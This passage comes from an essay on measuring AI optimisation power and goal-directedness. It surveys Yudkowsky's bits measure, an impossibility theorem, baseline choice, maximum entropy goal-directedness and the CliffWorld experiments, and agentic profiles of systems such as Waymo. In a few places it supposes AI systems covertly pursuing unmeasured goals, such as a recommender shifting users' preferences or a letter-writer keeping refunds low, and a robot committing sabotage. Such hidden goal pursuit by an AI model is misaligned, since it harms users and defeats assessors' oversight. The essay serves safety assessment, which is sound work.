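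The post abandons the formula for a different reason. Adding an impossible catastrophe to the list, with probability zero, changes the score, though something that can't happen shouldn't affect it at all. The post is wrong, however, that a bad enough catastrophe can push the score as low as one likes. When $u_{\min}$ is very low, all the other outcomes get almost equal weight and the score approaches Yudkowsky's original one.

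Another proposal, by John Wentworth, is to turn utilities into probabilities by making each outcome's probability proportional to $2^{u(x)}$. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the average length of a description of the outcome, in a code designed for those probabilities. MacDermott and co-authors show that the number of bits saved equals the gain in expected utility, $\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u]-\mathbb{E}_p[u]$, where $p_a$ is the distribution of outcomes with the system acting. The measure therefore still changes with the units of utility, as any raw difference in utility does.

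Altair wanted constant optimisation power to mean exponentially growing expected utility, so he divided the rate of gain by the absolute value of the current expected utility. This makes the score independent of the units of utility, but makes it depend on where zero is set. For example, if we divide a system's gain by the default expected utility in the same way, a system that raises expected utility from 1 to 2 scores 1. If we add 9 to every utility, the same system raises it from 10 to 11 and scores 0.1. Standard utility theory has no natural zero, but Altair suggested there may be one at the point where a system has no resources and can't do anything.

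Scott Garrabrant's proposal credits a system only with as much disturbance as its result required. It measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The score is

$$\text{OP}_G = \min_{p' \succeq p_a} D(p\,\|\,p')$$

where $p'$ ranges over every distribution with at least as much expected utility as the system achieved. If the robot tidies the room and also repaints it in a colour that it doesn't care about, the painting earns nothing, because a smaller change would have been just as good.

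If a coin lands heads half the time by default, an agent that wants heads scores 0.74 bits for getting it 90% of the time, 2.33 bits for 99%, and infinity for 100%. The last score is infinite because tails has zero probability under the achieved distribution but a probability of one half under the default. With the two distributions inside $D$ swapped, getting heads every time would score 1 bit, as on Yudkowsky's measure.

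### Six requirements and what they force

In their later post, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), MacDermott and co-authors write down what a utility-based measure $\text{OP}(p, p_a, u)$ ought to satisfy:

- **Continuity.** Small changes in $p$, $p_a$ or $u$ make only small changes in the score.
- **Invariance under positive scaling.** Multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes nothing.
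- **Invariance under translation.** Adding the same number to every utility changes nothing.
- **Zero for unchanged expected utility.** If $\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u]=\mathbb{E}_p[u]$, the score is 0.
- **Strict monotonicity.** Higher expected utility gives a higher score.
- **Convex-linearity.** A system that chooses at random between two policies gets the average of their scores, weighted by how often it chooses each.

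They add an informal seventh, that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". In particular, it shouldn't be expected utility under another name. The impossibility result is that the six formal requirements hold exactly when the measure is the expectation, under $p_a$, of a rescaled version of $u$ with its zero set at the default. In other words,

$$\text{OP}(p,p_a,u)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u]-\mathbb{E}_p[u]}{c(p,u)}$$

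where $c$ is a positive unit of measurement that varies continuously with $p$ and $u$, scales with $u$ and ignores translation.

The proof is short. Convex-linearity means that the score of a distribution is the average of scores for single outcomes. Strict monotonicity means that those single-outcome scores rank every gamble exactly as $u$ does. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the single-outcome scores must therefore be $\alpha u+\beta$ with $\alpha$ positive. The zero requirement then fixes $\beta$, and only the scale remains free. (An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has to be left out. Halving an agent's utilities again and again never changes its score, but in the limit it is indifferent and must score zero, which contradicts continuity.)

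So the six requirements are compatible with one another, and the clash is with the seventh. Each earlier proposal escapes by giving something up.

| Measure | Requirements it gives up |
|---|---|
| Share of outcomes ranked at least as high (Yudkowsky) | Continuity, zero for unchanged expected utility, strict monotonicity |
| Utility-weighted share | The same three |
| Gain in expected utility (Wentworth) | Invariance under positive scaling |
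| Gain divided by default expected utility (Altair) | Invariance under translation |
| Least disturbance (Garrabrant) | Convex-linearity |

Numerical examples show some of these losses. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. A system that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits of optimisation power on Yudkowsky's measure. A system that gets the best outcome half the time and the worst half the time has an expected utility of 2, but scores 0.79 bits on average. If the middle outcome's utility rises from 3 to 4, the score for reaching the best outcome stays at 1.58 bits until the two tie, then drops to 0.58. On Garrabrant's measure, an agent that is equally likely to leave the coin alone or to make it land heads 90% of the time gets heads 70% of the time overall. It scores 0.13 bits, although the average of the scores for the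 two options is 0.37.

*Optimisation Measures* treats the theorem as moderately strong evidence against finding an interesting measure of this kind. The evidence seems weaker than that, because a good choice of $c$ can make the measure informative. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst outcomes works poorly because an impossible catastrophe would shrink every score towards zero. But a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested measuring the system's gain in utility in standard deviations of the default distribution. This ignores impossible outcomes and meets all six requirements as long as the default leaves some uncertainty about utility. Statisticians often report effects this way. The theorem does mean that scores can't generally be read as bits, because a score proportional to a gain in utility needn't be the logarithm of any probability.

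Altair has since argued that utilities don't belong in a measure of optimisation, because optimisation is only movement up an ordering, and only agents that must choose between gambles need utilities. If he is right, breaking rules about expected utility is not a fault in Yudkowsky's measure. For safety, this seems to dismiss utilities too quickly, since a system that takes a small chance of disaster is choosing a gamble, and the assessor cares how bad the disaster would be.

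### The choice of baseline

All of these measures need a default distribution, and which one is chosen can matter more than the formula. Suppose the firm's heating controller gets the office to 19 degrees by nine o'clock on a January morning. If the default is no heating, and the office would be that warm on one such morning in 64, the controller has 6 bits of optimisation power. If the default is random switching, which would get the office that warm on one morning in four, the controller has 2 bits. If the default is a typical competitor's thermostat, which would do so on seven mornings in eight, the controller has 0.19 bits.

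The natural baseline for judging what difference a system makes is its absence, but absence is hard to define. Altair asks whether absence means that the system's matter is gone, that it is present but inactive, or that the system never existed. Without the controller, the office might have no heating, a boiler stuck on, or a caretaker who comes in early to turn a dial. Unplugging software is easy to imagine, but Altair found it harder to say what the absence of evolution would be.

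A reader of Altair's post proposed random behaviour as the baseline instead, with every possible output equally likely. This has the advantage of separating the quality of a system's choices from its physical strength. A paralysed person isn't less intelligent for being unable to raise an arm, and this baseline doesn't count the missing option against them. Altair replied that many systems have no clear list of outputs, that nothing justifies treating all outputs as equally likely, and that random outputs can be very destructive. A car with random inputs, for example, jerks about and hits things. If it gets through an hour undamaged one time in eight, while a parked car does so 999 times in 1,000, a driver who keeps the car undamaged for the hour scores 3 bits against the random baseline and about 0.001 bits against the parked one. A driver who leaves the car in the garage also scores 3 bits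 against the random baseline.

People often use a competitor as the baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky observes that a solution obvious to a human seems to need no optimisation, however hard a chimpanzee would find it. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 said AI had made no progress, since it still fell below the level of solutions they found obvious. This kind of baseline also shifts as competitors improve, so a chess program that never changes will score fewer bits every year as its rivals get better.

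For a safety assessment, the system's absence seems the best of the three baselines, because the decision is usually whether to run the system at all. A buyer would reasonably prefer the competitor as the baseline. Neither assessors nor buyers should compare scores that use different baselines.

Critics also worry that any baseline makes the score depend on what the assessor knows. The passenger on the way to the airport fully expects to arrive, so relative to his real beliefs, the friend driving him achieves nothing. To give the friend any credit, he has to imagine the car without a competent driver while keeping the rest of the city the same. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concluded that someone who knew everything would find no optimisers anywhere. The reply was that the bits measure a difference between two situations, not the assessor's surprise. The robot's score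 rises as the assessor becomes more certain that the room would stay untidy without it. Anyone who distrusts imagined situations can set up the same messy room twice and put the robot in only one of them.

### Luck

A system that does nothing can still score well on Yudkowsky's measure. If it leaves eight equally likely outcomes to chance, it averages 1.09 bits, because it gets 3 bits when the best outcome happens and never less than 0. Over a hundred such tasks, its scores would total about 109 bits on average. Yudkowsky allows for this by scoring plans instead of outcomes. Someone who has measured a plan's consequences many times, or knows their probabilities in advance, can score it by its expected utility, which averages out luck. A simpler correction is to subtract the baseline's average, which gives the idle system an average score of zero.

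Another objection is that the measure repeats a common mistake about p-values, which are probabilities of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance were at work. Suppose any optimiser in some field is known to achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence that no optimiser was present, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 attempts. The objection is right about detecting agents, which requires comparing how probable the result is with an optimiser and without one. The score still describes how high the outcome ranked.

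The score also doesn't reflect effort. A program that tries a million random answers and keeps the best will typically score about 20 bits, and a program that finds an equally good answer on its first attempt gets the same score. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores far higher. Yudkowsky leaves effort out deliberately, because a problem that defeats one mind may be trivial for another. That is probably the right decision for an assessor worried about consequences, since pressing the first button changes the world just as much whether it is easy or difficult.

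### Steering that makes things worse

Optimisation power can't be negative, because the probability of doing at least this well is never above 1. A system that reliably produces its own worst outcome scores 0, which is still below the 1.09 bits that a random choice among the eight outcomes would score on average. Garrabrant's measure as defined above can't fall below zero either, so *Optimisation Measures* subtracts a second term when expected utility falls, equal to the smallest disturbance that would restore a position as good as the default.

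That describes accidental damage, which MacDermott and co-authors call de-optimisation. For deliberate harm, or disoptimisation, they suggest measuring the least disturbance that would make things at least as bad as the system made them. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a vase would survive the day with probability 1023/1024, but survives only half the time with a cleaning robot in the room. The robot's effect is −4 bits if the damage is accidental and about −1 bit if it is sabotage. The assessor therefore has to decide what the robot was trying to do before measuring the harm, and here the accident scores worse than the sabotage. A better way to assess damage would be to fix one utility function for the people affected and apply the same formula to every robot.

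### Outcomes that would have happened anyway

We can predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom without being able to predict how it will bounce. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* asked whether this makes gravity highly intelligent. One reply was that the probabilities of the individual bounces are enough to predict where the ball ends up, whereas the probabilities of a chess champion's individual moves are not enough to predict that he will win unless we also know that he is trying to. Another was that gravity never moves water a short way uphill so that it can flow much further downhill later. *Defining optimization* instead counts any system that settles into a stable state as an optimiser, and treats agents as the more interesting kind.

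The baseline handles many such cases. Suppose an assessor scores systems by counting outcomes, and her list includes a million in which the laws of physics break. Any system that prefers the laws to hold then gets about 20 bits whenever they do. Measured against a realistic default distribution, it gets none, because the laws would have held anyway. The pinball also gets none, because the slope of the table would do the same to any ball.

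Backups are harder to measure. Suppose the firm installs a second heating controller that takes over whenever the first one fails. If the assessor removes either one alone, the office stays just as warm, so each controller scores almost zero. Removing both would reveal the full 6 bits, but she can do this only if she knows about the second controller.

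## Agency as behaviour that a goal predicts

With a backup installed, the heating controller makes no difference to how warm the office is. But anyone who watched it could still predict its switching very well by assuming that it was trying to hold the office at 19 degrees. An agency index could measure how well an assumed goal like this predicts a system's behaviour. It would also help assessors find the system's own ranking of outcomes, which optimisation power requires but doesn't supply.

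*Intentional Systems* (1971), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, describes three ways that someone playing against a chess computer can try to predict its moves. From the physical stance, she uses the laws of nature to work out what every circuit will do. From the design stance, she follows the program and assumes that the machine runs it properly. From the intentional stance, she assumes that the computer has the goal of winning and some information about the board, and then looks for its best move. The best chess computers of 1971 were too complicated for even their designers to predict from the program, so the intentional stance was the only practical one. It fails when the computer plays badly or when the player can't find the best move herself.

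Dennett calls something an intentional system if people can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Something is therefore an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict it, and Dennett regards doubts about whether a chess computer really has beliefs and desires as misplaced. The computer's opponent can treat it as having them while its repairman treats it as a physical mechanism, without either contradicting the other. Ascribing beliefs and desires also helps predict what animals will do. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without knowing anything about its training.

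An index has to say how much the goal helps with prediction, and what the alternative is.

### Agents and devices

For Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, the alternative is a mechanical rule. A device, in their terms, follows a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs. An agent has a goal and usually picks the best action for it, with some rate of mistakes. If both descriptions start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system is an agent:

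$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the sequence of inputs and $y$ is the sequence of outputs. $M_g$ is the probability of those outputs averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and $M_d$ is their probability averaged over all the rules.

A falling stone is classed as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat could be classed as a device or an agent, since its rule and its goal are about equally short. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that can play well without looking ahead, so it only reacts to the board. But describing that network mechanically would take an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short, which favours classing it as an agent.

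Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons, and the possible devices reacted only to the square in front and the last move. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. When it wandered to the blue balloon in 66 steps, although 36 would have been enough, the odds that it was an agent were about 98,000 to one. The less efficient walk got the higher odds, probably because a longer walk provides more evidence. The formula therefore measures confidence that a system is an agent, not how strongly it pursues a goal.

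The result also depends on which goals the observer allows. One triangle headed for a balloon, then turned away and went to another. The odds were about a trillion to one that it was a device if agents could never change their goals, but hundreds of trillions to one that it was an agent if they could. Another triangle moved at random for 100 steps, and the formula gave a 92% probability that it was a device. Guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would have predicted the walk better than either the agent or the device description, but the formula doesn't include pure chance as a possible explanation.

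The result also depends on which rules the observer considers. Suppose the observer considers every rule that a computer could follow and gives shorter programs more weight. Anyone can rewrite an agent as a device by attaching a general planning program, so the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed a limit set by that program's length, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the computing time they use. They then have to add a penalty for agents' goals, because agents' planning time isn't penalised and everything might otherwise look like an agent.

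### Changing the consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) criticise the approach of Orseau and colleagues because it considers only what a system actually does, which may lead to attributing a goal to something that produces an outcome by luck. For example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe might be described as having the goal of stopping water. The approach also works poorly when a system makes a single yes-or-no decision, because no description in terms of a goal could be much shorter than the decision itself.

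Kenton and colleagues instead define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Mr Jones would probably run his sprinkler less if his grass needed less water, whereas the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time if it chooses right and 30% if it chooses left. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will choose left. It would also switch to left if that probability stayed at 0.9 but the ice made it slip three times in four.

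A further experiment distinguishes what the mouse wants from its means of getting it. The experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese the same wherever it stands. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that finds which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that it gives the right answer under five assumptions. Two of these are unrealistic for a large AI system, namely that every agent makes the best choice in every situation and that experimenters can make each variable depend on its causes in any way they like.

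The thermostat wired to an air conditioner fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the wiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, the same way. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer learns. A language model might pass without retraining if telling it about a change were enough to make it act differently.

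*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of this definition. It requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that relationship changes so that it performs at least as well as before. Each requirement could be a matter of degree, but the definition treats each as either met or unmet, so it doesn't provide the number that an index needs.

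### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure that compares how well a goal predicts a system's decisions with how well chance predicts them.

The difficulty is to decide what a goal predicts. If the observer assumes perfect pursuit, a single mistake has probability zero and refutes the hypothesis. MacDermott and colleagues instead consider every level of expected utility that the system could attain. For each level, they take the policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which tells the observer to assume nothing beyond what is given, in this case the level of success. The resulting family of policies runs from perfect pursuit through pure chance to perfect failure. The score comes from whichever member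 of the family best predicts the real policy $\pi$:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

$U$ is the utility function and $\pi'$ ranges over the family. The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$, where $\text{Pa}_D$ is the information available for a decision and $|D|$ is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well $\pi'$ predicts the decision. The second is the score for guessing every option with equal probability, so subtracting it gives the improvement over chance. The average is over the system's actual behaviour.

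When there is only one decision, every member of the family has the form

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\big)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]\big)}$$

where $s$ is what the system observes and $d$ is an option. The number $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At zero the policy is pure chance, and as $\beta$ grows the policy picks the best option more and more reliably.

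The example is another mouse, this time without ice. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse sees it and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The formula says that a mouse with rationality $\beta$ goes towards the cheese with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$. This equals 0.8 when $\beta$ is $\ln 2$, and that member of the family predicts the real mouse best. Its average log-probability is

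$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$$

A coin toss would score $\ln \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.69$. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average log-probability is 0 and its MEG is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

The example shows why the family has to include imperfect policies. An observer who knew that the 0.8 mouse wanted the cheese, but expected it to go there 99% of the time, would score −0.93, which is worse than she would score by predicting 50%.

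MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. The perfect mouse's MEG is 0.69, and its move is $e^{0.69} \approx 2$ times as probable under the goal as under chance. For the 0.8 mouse the typical ratio is only about 1.2, so a single trial provides very little evidence that its policy is goal-directed.

With a sequence of decisions, the formula for $\pi_\beta$ also has to allow for the mistakes that the same policy will make later. The search for the best $\beta$ is still simple. It raises $\beta$ when the real system attains a higher expected utility than the model, and lowers $\beta$ when the system attains a lower one. Predictive accuracy has only one peak as $\beta$ varies, so the search can't get stuck at a lower peak.

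### What changes the score and what doesn't

Doubling every utility doesn't change MEG, because the best $\beta$ halves and the predictions stay the same. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change it either. A common shortcut in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer goals from behaviour, puts the utility function straight into the formula with $\beta$ fixed at 1, so its results depend on the scale of the utilities. For the perfect mouse, doubling the utilities to 2 for getting the cheese and −2 for missing it raises the average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018, which makes the mouse seem more devoted to cheese when only the units have changed.

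MEG lies between zero and the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. A purely random policy scores zero. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal one. When several actions are equally good, the best prediction is spread over them, which lowers the score. The maximum rises with the number of decisions, which makes it harder to compare systems.

If a system can't affect something, its MEG with respect to that thing is zero, because every policy does equally well and the most random one predicts the system's behaviour no better than chance. An automatic blind that comes down before sunny days therefore scores zero for pursuing sunshine, however closely its movements match the weather. If the heating controller's backup corrects every mistake, the controller's choices no longer affect the office's temperature, so its MEG with respect to temperature is also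 zero, even though it follows the same rule as before.

MEG measures how consistently a system pursues a goal, and we can infer almost nothing from it about how much the system achieves. A system with very little influence can still get a full score. Suppose the floor is so icy that the mouse reaches the square it chooses only 51% of the time. Choosing the cheese is still the only optimal policy, so a mouse that always does so scores 0.69 nats, the same as on dry ground, but its empowerment over its position is less than a thousandth of a bit.

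A policy that minimises a utility function can score as highly as one that maximises it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 nats, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the two could be distinguished by making the score negative whenever a policy does worse than chance. They leave this out for simplicity, but an assessor should probably include it. Otherwise a medical program could get the same score for patients' health whether it reliably cured them or reliably made them worse.

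### Goals that nobody has specified

An assessor may suspect that a recommendation system is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. The assessor can then compute MEG for every utility function in some class and keep the highest score. The class can include all utility functions over a target variable, which is the feature of the world that the suspected goal is about. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are only three cases to consider: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese or is indifferent.

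The same behaviour can score differently depending on the target. A mouse that always turns right finds the cheese half the time, so it scores zero when the target is the cheese, but 0.69 nats when the target is its own final position. Some targets also have to include the system's instructions. A taxi driver looks very goal-directed when the target includes the address each passenger gives her, but without those addresses she doesn't seem to favour any particular street.

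Agents with distant goals usually have nearer ones too. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about what they call pseudo-terminal goals, which covers some of these cases. Let $D$ be the decisions, $T$ a later target and $S$ a set of variables in between. If the decisions provide no further information about $T$ once $S$ is known, then

$$\text{MEG}_T(D) \le \text{MEG}_S(D)$$

The proof assigns each intermediate state the average utility of what follows from it. Every policy then has the same expected utility whether the observer counts utility at $S$ or at $T$, so the observer can make any prediction from a goal at $S$ that they could make from a goal at $T$. A system that is goal-directed towards the state of the world next week must therefore look at least as goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow, so an assessor doesn't have to wait for the distant future.

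The theorem needs the condition about information. The heating controller aims at 19 degrees and uses the boiler to get there, but it doesn't aim to have the boiler on, since it turns the boiler on in cold weather and off in warm weather. The boiler's state alone doesn't satisfy the condition, because the controller's decision also carries information about how cold the room was, which affects how warm the room will be later. The theorem applies if $S$ includes both the boiler's state and the earlier temperature.

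The theorem also implies that MEG can't always distinguish what a system wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else. More generally, behaviour alone may not identify a system's goal because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. Dennett's mouse might run right because it wants the cheese it has seen there, or because it wants to avoid the cat on the left and hasn't noticed the cheese.

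### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the top row between them is a cliff. Wind blows the agent an extra square up with probability 0.3, so walking along the edge is dangerous. The goal square gives a reward of 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. They calculated two scores for each policy. For known-utility MEG, they used the environment's reward as the goal. For unknown-utility MEG, they used a small neural network to search for the utility function over the squares that best predicted the policy.

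In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy except for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its moves, which were random. Both scores fell towards zero as the randomness increased.

| Fraction of random moves | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

The fall in unknown-utility MEG is the more informative result, because the search allowed any goal over the squares, however strange, and still found none that made random behaviour look purposeful.

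The gap between the columns is also large. With only a tenth of its moves random, the policy already scored ten times lower on the known goal than on the best goal the search could find, probably because random moves beside a cliff lose a lot of reward. In this kind of environment, known-utility MEG depends on a policy only through its expected utility, so two policies that earn the same reward get the same score even if they behave quite differently. An agent that heads for the goal but sometimes falls off the cliff can therefore score as low as one that wanders cautiously.

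In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used optimal policies but made the goal easier by extending the goal region from one square to two, three and four squares along the top row and the last column.

| Length of goal region | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Known-utility MEG fell by half as the goal grew, though it rose slightly at the last step. Many policies reach a large goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. Unknown-utility MEG hardly changed. The optimal policy always went to the nearest part of the goal region, and a goal consisting of only the squares in that part predicted its behaviour much better than the true goal did. Fewer policies do well on this narrower goal, so doing well on it is stronger evidence that the agent was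 pursuing it.

An assessor who used unknown-utility MEG to identify the agent's goal would therefore get the wrong answer. The reward did not favour the nearest squares, and the agent went there only because they were convenient. The score is still a useful sign that the agent was pursuing some goal.

For the one-square goal, the unknown-utility score came out below the known-utility score. This shouldn't be possible if the class of utility functions includes the true reward, because the unknown-utility score is a maximum over the class. The network probably didn't find the best function. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their search can stop at a good function rather than the best one, so it gives only a lower bound on the maximum.

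### What a low score leaves open

These experiments ran on a laptop in a world of forty squares. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be impractical for systems with many more variables. It also requires enough access to the environment to run different policies and measure what happens, so records of past behaviour aren't enough. An assessor doesn't need a complete causal model or have to worry about hidden confounders. She could test the heating controller this way on a few winter nights, but to test the letter-writer she would have to send real customers letters written by other policies, including a random one.

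The choice of variables is a deeper problem. If the target is the system's own actions, and the class of utility functions is wide enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. A recorded station announcement, for example, would count as perfectly goal-directed towards playing itself. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would reveal little. They avoid the problem by choosing targets that exclude the system's actions, and mention a penalty for complicated utility functions as an alternative. The assessor can also miss the target that matters. The letter-writer might score close to zero for customers' satisfaction because it is pursuing something nobody thought to measure, such as keeping refunds low. Even with the right target, the score may depend on whether the assessor records it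 as yes or no or in fine detail.

MacDermott and colleagues therefore read MEG as a measure of the evidence that a particular set of variables provides about a system's goals. A low score means that this evidence is lacking, not that the system has no goal. CliffWorld supports this reading, because the agent with a four-square goal got half the score of the agent with a one-square goal, although both policies were optimal.

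High scores also need careful interpretation. MEG compares a goal's predictions with chance, whereas Orseau and colleagues compared them with those of a mechanical rule. The rule "below 19 degrees, switch on" predicts the heating controller's behaviour perfectly. The goal of keeping the office warm adds nothing for anyone who knows that rule, but the controller can still have a high MEG. A system can also score highly because a goal happens to fit its behaviour. If a valve is stuck shut and shut happens to be the best position, an assessor who models it as choosing between open and shut will give it the full 0.69 nats. The rock in the pipe is a problem for MEG too.

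MEG describes behaviour only in the situations where it was measured, and MacDermott and colleagues call this failure to generalise its main drawback compared with the causal test of Kenton and colleagues. Suppose a mouse has always found its cheese under a lamp. The goal of reaching the lamp and the goal of reaching the cheese predict its behaviour equally well until someone moves the lamp. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves differ and take the system into different parts of the environment.

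One remedy would be to recalculate MEG after changing what the system's actions lead to. This would combine MEG with the causal test, but MacDermott and colleagues leave it to future work. They do think MEG has advantages over the current causal test, which requires someone to label certain variables as mechanisms and can find an agent in one diagram of the mouse but not in another that describes the same facts. Another remedy would be to look inside the system to find out which variables its goals concern. In 2024 they judged the methods for this too immature, though they hoped to apply MEG to a network's internal states as well as its behaviour.

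## Agency as scores on several dimensions

An assessor who can't test the letter-writer with thousands of experimental letters can still ask people to rate it. Raters can separately score each property that people call agency, so a system that works alone but can do very little scores high on one property and low on another. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) recommends thinking about agents in general this way, as having several dimensions that may each be more or less developed, instead of searching for one correct definition.

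### Four dimensions and the grades of efficacy

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They arrived at these four dimensions by comparing seven definitions of an agent that computer scientists published between 1995 and 2024, but they concede that not all seven mention generality.

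The autonomy scale is adapted from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving vehicles. At level 0 the system acts only as the person in charge dictates, at level 2 that person must be ready to take over at any time, and at level 5 nobody oversees it. Goal complexity runs from having no goal, through breaking a goal into subgoals, to generating new goals without limit. Generality runs from no ability in any domain, through mastery of a single game, to ability at every cognitive task humans do.

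Efficacy, the dimension closest to steering, has two parts. The first is how much control the system has over its environment. Some systems only observe. Constrained systems make small changes that are usually local and temporary, intermediate systems make substantial and lasting changes, and comprehensive systems have close to full control. The second part is how much the environment matters to people. A simulated environment has strict boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the system affects the world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, the system moves things itself, and the results may be impossible to undo.

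| Control | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The firm's heating controller makes small changes in a physical environment, so it gets a 3. The letter-writer works through a clerk and gets a 2 or a 3, depending on how much effect its letters have.

Below the top row, each grade is the sum of a control score of 1, 2 or 3 and an environment score of 0, 1 or 2. One step up in the importance of the environment therefore raises the grade as much as one step up in control, and a program with complete control of a video game gets the same 3 as the heating controller. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grades as heuristics and expect others to adjust the weighting or add considerations such as speed and scale. Digital actions are harder to grade because they may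 not fit any of the three environments. For example, if the letter-writer used its bank password to make a payment, no person would act as an intermediary and no tangible object would move.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest measuring control by empowerment on a scale from 0 to 1, with cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.67 between the constrained, intermediate and comprehensive grades. But empowerment is measured in bits and has no fixed maximum, so anyone using the scale has to choose what to divide it by. If they divide by the most information that the system's own actions could carry, a heating controller with a reliable on-off switch scores 1 bit out of 1, and its control is graded comprehensive. If they divide by all the uncertainty in the environment, almost every system is graded constrained.

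A system's four grades together form its agentic profile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give four examples:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car gets a 4 for autonomy because it drives without human control, though it may ask for help in unusual situations. It also gets a 4 for efficacy, because it takes physical actions that it mostly can't reverse, and a 4 for goal complexity, because it has to balance safety, speed and comfort while it plans a route. It gets only a 2 for generality because all it does is drive.

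AlphaGo's efficacy is harder to agree on. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it a 1 because it can't change the rules of Go and affects only the results of games. But a careful rater could also defend a 3, the score for comprehensive control of a simulated environment, because AlphaGo has completely mastered the game.

### Which dimensions to rate

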